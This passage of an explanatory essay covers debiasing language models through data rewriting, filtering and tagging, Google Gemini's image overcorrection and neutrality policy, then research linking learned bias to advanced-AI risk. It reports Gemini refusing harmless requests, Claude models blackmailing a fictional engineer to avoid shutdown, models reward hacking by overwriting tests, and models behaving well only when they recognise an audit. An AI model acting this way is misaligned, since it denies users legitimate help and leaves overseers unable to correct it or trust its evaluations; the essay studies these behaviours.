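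Instead of using a word list, developers can have a language model rewrite the training data. Trhlik and colleagues tested this on their small model, using another model to swap references to gender and race at random throughout the corpus. Bias fell further than with simple gender swaps, and performance improved slightly. They suggest that the rewritten text was more varied and covered more attributes.

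### Filtering and tagging pretraining text

Another option is to remove text. Udagawa and colleagues deleted negative portrayals from their web sentences until these made up at most 1% of the mentions of any group. The word "supremacist" then appeared in sentences about white people at 19% of its earlier rate, and "terrorist" in sentences about Arabs at 46%. Harmless associations, such as "hospitality" with Arabs, stayed the same or became slightly stronger. But the deleted sentences included accurate reports of racist attacks, so a model trained on the rest might know less about such attacks.

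*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) kept the unwanted text and labelled it. A classifier scored every sentence, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one based on its score. The model learned to predict text given the marker, and users then began their prompts with "good". In a small model, the average toxicity score of generated text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. This worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback.

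One reason for keeping the text was earlier evidence that filtering weakens models and can amplify social biases. However, the experiments covered offensive language, personal data and programming style, which are easier to tag than stereotypes. Each of the 90 "he" sentences is acceptable by itself, so a classifier that scores one sentence at a time has no basis for marking any of them as bad. To leave 10 "he" and 10 "she" sentences under the "good" marker, developers would have to pick 80 "he" sentences arbitrarily and mark them as bad.

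More recent work filters text more finely. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful passages with an explanation of the harm, to preserve historical and scientific information. To keep models from learning medicine, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Token filtering achieved this with less damage to other abilities than document filtering, and it became more effective as models grew.

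They did not test stereotypes, but the idea might help with the engineer corpus. Deleting 80 "he" sentences balances the pronouns but leaves only 20 sentences about engineers. Excluding just those 80 pronouns from the loss balances them equally well, and the model can still learn from everything else in all 100 sentences.

### Whether repairs in pretraining last

A company that fine-tunes a repaired model may bring the bias back. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They fine-tuned it to identify occupations from over 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

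The researchers removed a gender direction from the model's word representations before fine-tuning. This reduced the model's bias, but the fine-tuned classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. Removing a direction this way often leaves associations that a classifier can recover, so the repair may have been too weak. But they also fine-tuned a network with no pretraining, and its pattern of bias across occupations was nearly the same (correlation 0.93).

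The fine-tuning data explained most of the differences between occupations. A 10% increase in the share of biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5% rise in women's recognition rate relative to men's. Yet balancing the pronouns in each occupation barely changed the results.

The experiment on toxic comments suggests why changing one stage may not be enough. The researchers removed every comment that mentioned a group, such as gay or Jewish people, from the fine-tuning data. The table shows the correlation between the resulting pattern of bias and the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

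| | Group mentions kept | Group mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the original) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern disappeared only when both changes were made together. Each stage could produce much of the bias on its own, so repairing only one looked ineffective. The pretrained model rated the single word "gay" as toxic. If developers used such a classifier to filter or tag pretraining text, they would suppress harmless writing about gay people.

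Other results are more favourable to early repairs. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that debiasing a model before fine-tuning held promise, though challenges remained. Sivakumar and colleagues argue that Steed and colleagues' conclusion does not extend to models adapted through prompts. They found that biases across occupations before and after instruction tuning correlated at 0.99 in Mistral 7B and 0.98 in Falcon 40B. When they prompted instruction-tuned models to do the pronoun task, the resulting biases correlated with the models' original biases at 0.94 or higher.

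These correlations describe the pattern of bias across occupations, so they would still be 1 if tuning halved the bias for every occupation. Instruction tuning lowered average bias from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, since they did not debias a pretrained model and then prompt it.

The two studies are compatible because fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies gives a model far more new evidence about occupations than a short prompt does. A company that fine-tunes a classifier should therefore check its own data first, while a company that offers a general assistant has more reason to repair the pretrained model.

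### Separating a shortcut from the intended feature

If the labels are correct and the model has learned a shortcut, developers need examples in which the shortcut fails. For the hair-colour network, these are photographs of blond men. How many they need depends on how close training gets to the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training that stops within ε of the best possible score may settle on a shortcut if no more than a share ε of the data exposes it.

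Suppose ε is 5%, a dataset has 10,000 examples, and the shortcut fails completely in 100 of them. A model that always follows the shortcut loses only 1% of the reward, so training may stop there. Adding 422 more examples where the shortcut fails completely raises their share to 522/10,422, just over 5%, and the model no longer scores well enough.

Sivakumar and colleagues' pronoun task is a small test of such examples. In half of its sentences, the structure shows whom the pronoun refers to, so a model that relies on occupational stereotypes there is using a shortcut. The researchers put 100 solved examples in Llama 3 8B's prompt.

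| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy where one answer is correct | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 27.8% |
| 100 that fit the stereotype | 96.9% | 30.6% |
| 100 that contradict it | 90.5% | 20.6% |
| 100 mixed, some with no correct answer | 83.1% | 18.3% |

Examples that contradicted the stereotype reduced bias but also lowered accuracy somewhat. When the researchers drew more of these examples from the occupations with the strongest bias, average bias fell to 15.1%. But in sentences with one correct answer, the model was now often biased in the opposite direction. It may have learned another shortcut, choosing whichever answer goes against the stereotype.

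### Google's image generator

Google's Gemini chatbot is a well-known example of overcorrecting for bias, from February 2024. Without correction, image generators are more likely to show lighter-skinned men when asked for a person, according to Value The Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*. Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people instead. Users then found that it drew America's Founding Fathers as people of colour, according to Morris (2024), *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*. MobileSyrup reported that it also produced racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

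Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Someone who asks for football players probably wants to see more than one ethnicity, but someone who asks for a white veterinarian or a historical scene should get what they asked for. Google's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

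Gemini's images of diverse Founding Fathers are best understood as the result of a new specification error. Google wanted variety when a prompt left people's identity open and accuracy when it did not, but by Raghavan's account the tuning only accounted for the first case. A model that showed a range of people in every image was doing what it had been tuned to do. Developers would make the same mistake if they balanced every pronoun in a corpus, even in stories about a British engineering firm in 1950.

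Google has not published the tuning data, so another reading is possible. If the data included only open requests, such as one for football players, the feedback was correct and the model extended it too far. That would be goal misgeneralisation. The refusals fit that description better, because Raghavan says the model wrongly interpreted harmless prompts as sensitive. On either reading, the developers needed to specify the exceptions and test them before launch. Michigan Public (2024) quotes a promise of updated product guidelines, better launch procedures and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

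### Who decides the target

Google and its critics agreed that the historical images were wrong, but often there is no such agreement. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (*Federal Register*, 2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, with exceptions for national security systems. The policy is still taking effect. In *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper (2026) reports on an October 2026 memo to the Defense Department's acquisition leaders.

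One example in the order's *Federal Register* text is a model that refused to create images celebrating white people's achievements but created them for people of other races. A matched-pair audit would detect this, and people who disagree about much else could agree that it is unequal treatment.

The engineer example is harder. The 90% figure came from the text without anyone intentionally encoding it, but a developer who lowers it to 50% does so deliberately. One official might see the change as an ideological judgement, while another might see it as removing an unfounded assumption about a user's engineer. The principle of truth-seeking doesn't settle the matter, because the 90% figure is accurate about the corpus but we can't infer anything from it about that particular engineer.

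In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political even-handedness. Anthropic's gives a model paired requests from opposing political positions and compares how fully it helps with each. OpenAI's also counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own. Publishing such a test lets outsiders see and dispute the company's target. But the company still chooses the topics and the scoring, and equal treatment can conflict with accuracy. If one of two paired requests relies on a false crime statistic, a truthful model has to correct only that user.

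More training cannot resolve this kind of dispute. Gabriel proposes looking for a fair way to choose principles, and Stanczak and colleagues propose involving affected communities. Both proposals concern who decides. A company could invite those communities to help set the target, publish it with the reasons and any objections before testing, and then report results against it. People who reject the target could at least tell whether the model meets it.

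### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a bank's model has learned its loan officers' bias against women, but the developers attribute the bias to a shortcut and collect 10,000 more applications from women. The same loan officers label the new data, so the bias remains, as with the hiring model in Suresh and Guttag's story. The bank has paid for data that didn't help, and may now believe it has fixed the problem.

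The opposite mistake can be as harmful. Suppose the officers were fair and approved anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Among 1,000 women who apply, 800 have short credit histories and a 60% chance of repaying, while 200 have long histories and a 90% chance. The model has learned to ignore a woman's credit history and assigns every woman the average chance of repaying, 66%, so it rejects them all.

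If the developers decide that the target undervalues women, they may add 14 points to every woman's score. The model then approves all 1,000, and about 340 of them default, which damages their credit and the bank's finances. If the developers instead add enough examples of women with long credit histories, the model can learn to use that history for women too. It then approves the 200 women whom a fair officer would have approved, and about 20 default.

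## Learned bias and the risks of more advanced AI

The bank in the last example would notice its mistake once borrowers began to default. Developers may get less warning from AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. Some researchers see learned bias as an early example of what could go wrong with such systems, while others expect the most dangerous failures to be different.

### From stereotypes about people to expectations about AI

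Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AI that performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. One of their arguments starts from social bias:

1. Language models inherit biases from their training text. C4, a large collection of web pages, tends to discuss Arabs more negatively, and so do models trained on it.
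2. Models can also act on facts that they have only read about. After training on descriptions of a chatbot that answers in German, a model answered in German when prompted to act as that chatbot, although it had seen no examples of the chatbot's answers.
3. The internet contains many predictions that powerful AI will be hard to align. A model could learn from them that AI systems tend to misbehave, and then misbehave itself.

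Alex Turner, one of the paper's core contributors, calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. A model can reproduce a stereotype, such as linking engineers with men, just by continuing text the way its sources did. But to misbehave because of a blog post about misbehaving AI, a model also has to apply a description of AI in general to its own situation.

The DeepMind paper proposes filtering "AI doom" text out of the training data, or suppressing its influence in other ways, such as editing the model's internals. Either could make the model less capable. In particular, a model that knows little about misaligned AI would be less useful for alignment research, and developers may need AI's help with that research if AI speeds up its own development. Shah and colleagues suggest training a separate variant for such research, under tighter safeguards.

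As in the engineer example, a base model that predicts AI will misbehave has learned accurately from what people write. But if its developers wanted a trustworthy assistant, they trained it on the wrong target, which is an outer alignment failure.

### Experiments on text about misbehaving AI

Hu, Wright and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's models in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that violates the intent of a request, for instance by overwriting the tests that grade a program. The researchers generated two sets of documents, one describing a Claude that often hacks its rewards and the other a Claude that never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it.

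Further training on the first set raised a Haiku model's rate of reward hacking from 4.1% to 7.2%, while training on the second set instead lowered it to 2.9%. In the largest model of a separate series, the first set raised the rate from 4.7% to 9.1% and the second lowered it to 3.5%. Two other models in that series only partly fitted this pattern.

Realistic post-training removed the most harmful effects, including the increase in overwriting tests, although one method left a slight rise in deceptive reasoning. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking also remained, some of which may be due to chance. In another experiment, after fine-tuning had made reward-seeking very rare, the researchers trained the models in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. Models previously trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude became substantially more reward-seeking than the others. The documents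 therefore affected later learning even after their effect on behaviour seemed to be gone.

Hu and colleagues further trained already pretrained models on a concentrated set of documents. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each. They removed most text about AI from one model's data. They gave two others invented documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved badly or well.

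They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The researchers kept the rest out of the documents to test whether any effect would generalise.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
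|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would score 50%, so the models trained on ordinary text and on extra bad examples were close to indifferent, while the one trained on good examples had a clear preference. The bad examples made no difference in the scenarios they did not cover. The improvement from removing ordinary writing about AI is better evidence that such writing does harm. But that comparison is imperfect, because the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and the researchers replaced it by repeating other documents.

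The differences shrank but remained after instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one given good examples. Unexpectedly, the model given bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues note that the safety data in their post-training dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content, not with deception or power-seeking. They also lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random seeds.

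A test on a stronger model was less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, on 230,000 of the same documents. The researchers then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. On Tice and colleagues' scenarios, good and bad examples still had opposite effects, though smaller ones. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document gave similar results on most tests. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained on neither kind. The models had no safety training, so it cannot explain why the differences shrank.

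Anthropic got a more positive result while investigating why its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- Post-training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake.
- The models had generalised badly from training on other tasks.
- Safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when the models acted as agents they fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AI.

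The researchers now favour the last explanation. Reinforcement learning improved the models' behaviour, which counts against the other two. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. When the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI that were not specifically about blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In other runs, gains from documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

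Vermes (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, quotes the company as saying that the original source of Claude's behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments show that good stories help, but they don't establish that the bad ones caused the behavior, because nobody retrained Claude without them. Vermes adds that a critic might ask why Anthropic doesn't take responsibility. That objection fits the view that training data are part of the objective, because the company chose the text.

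It is hard to say why Anthropic's documents helped more than OpenAI's, since the models, documents, later training and tests all differed. Kutasov and colleagues strongly emphasise explaining why an action is right. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents about different guidelines. As with the reward models built on Llama and Gemma, what a model learned earlier affects how it generalises from later feedback.

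Some researchers expect the effect to be minor. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training influences a model's values far more than pretraining does. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a robot from a film. The group expects goals such as power-seeking to come mainly from training on difficult tasks, which will take up a growing share of computing power. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation suggests, in reply, that pretraining matters most in situations that post-training has not covered. Turner himself called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

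### What changes as systems become more capable

If a model learns a bias by accurately predicting its training text, better prediction brings it closer to that text, whether that raises or lowers its bias. A stronger model can also distinguish more contexts. It might write "he" about engineers only when a prompt resembles the writing of someone who would do the same, so an average over many prompts would be a poor guide to what any one user sees. Expectations about AI may depend on context in a similar way. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Hubinger's concern that the problem could become far worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AI, because the text about such systems appears far more negative.

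Better networks may rely less on shortcuts because they have less need of them. A network that recognises blond hair equally well on everyone gains little from using gender. But shortcuts can also become harder to find. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) warn that when supervisors penalise the misbehaviour they catch, a capable system may learn which misbehaviour goes unnoticed. The larger models that Hofmann and colleagues tested showed a mild version of this pattern, with less overt but more covert prejudice, though not necessarily for this reason. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Transformer cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, of evaluations in which Claude Sonnet 4 inferred this less than 10% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it over 80% of the time. A model that recognised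 a matched-pair audit could treat the two applicants equally during the audit and still discriminate elsewhere.

A wrongly specified objective does more harm in a more capable system, because the system pursues it more effectively. Suppose a recruiting system's score adds half a standard deviation to every man's rating, and equal numbers of equally qualified men and women apply. If the system accepts the top half, 60% of those it accepts are men. If it can search a much larger pool and accept only the top 1%, the figure rises to about 80%, because stronger selection magnifies the effect of the same scoring error.

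It also matters whether the error lies in the system's predictions or in its goal. Ngo and colleagues describe a planner with one learned part that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores those results. Improving the predictions helps if they are wrong, but it can make matters worse if the scoring is biased, because the planner gets better at reaching the wrong outcome. For example, an automated recruiter whose scoring favors men would use better predictions to find more ways to select them.

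### Whether stereotypes are relevant to existential risk

An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Researchers who connect bias with such risks usually begin by treating bias as an existing alignment failure. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists stereotypical biases among the "alignment and safety failures" of pretrained models, alongside leaks of private information. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a social sense of "alignment", in which a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends. A system that reproduces prejudice is misaligned in this sense whatever its goals are. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also discusses discriminatory algorithms under the heading of value alignment,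 which it calls especially important for AI because these systems can act with relative autonomy.

The long-term worry is value lock-in, in which powerful AI fixes today's values in place. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that if humanity does not reconsider its values after developing strong AI, whatever value systems exist at the time may be amplified and carried into the future. *ProgressGym* (2024) argues that lock-in is already a pressing concern, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot prevent it because the people who give the feedback share the blind spots of their time. The paper cites the abolition of slavery as an example of the moral progress that has historically counteracted lock-in, and offers tests of whether AI systems can follow and anticipate such changes.

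Models could slow a change in attitudes. Suppose the share of engineers whom people call "he" falls from 90% to 70% over a generation, but half of the text about engineers in the next training corpus comes from an older model that still writes "he" 90% of the time. A new model that copies this corpus accurately will write "he" 80% of the time. People can still filter the corpus or correct the model, so the change is delayed but the old pattern isn't locked in. Lock-in would require people to lose the ability or the wish to make these corrections.

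*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) agrees that powerful AI should not perpetuate present moral failures, and notes that the ancient Greeks might have given it values that we would find unethical. But it argues that we should still develop ways to control AI, because losing control could be an existential catastrophe. It recommends building systems that deliberately adapt as moral views improve, without letting their goals drift unintentionally.

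Ngo and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, expect large-scale risk to come from systems that plan towards misaligned goals, and that seek resources and avoid shutdown because doing so would help with almost any goal. A stereotype is more like a belief than a goal, so it requires no planning. On this view, if developers can remove stereotypes, that is weak evidence that they could correct a system that was trying to resist correction.

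One reply is that lock-in does not require an AI with goals of its own, because obedient systems could entrench a prejudice if enough institutions relied on them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that language models have no intrinsic reason to dominate or exterminate people because they lack anything like biological drives. On this view, the remaining problem is that a helpful system may unintentionally violate ethical norms, which makes bias a more typical failure than a takeover. However, Ngo and colleagues' argument does not depend on drives, since a system could seek power as a means to completing a task it had learned to pursue.

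DeepMind's definitions fall between the two positions. Shah and colleagues count harm as misalignment if the system knowingly acts against its developers' intent, and as a mistake if it does not know it will cause harm. They interpret "knowingly" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias a model has learned. A stereotype could therefore count as misalignment, but the paper covers only harms serious enough to affect humanity as a whole.

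The blackmail tests come closest to a case that both sides could use. The model took several steps to avoid shutdown, which resembles the planning that Ngo and colleagues describe. But Kutasov and colleagues think it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do, which is closer to a stereotype. Researchers could test this explanation by making the scenario less like fiction and blocking the blackmail. A model following a story should then mostly stop trying to avoid shutdown, while one planning to survive should look for another way.
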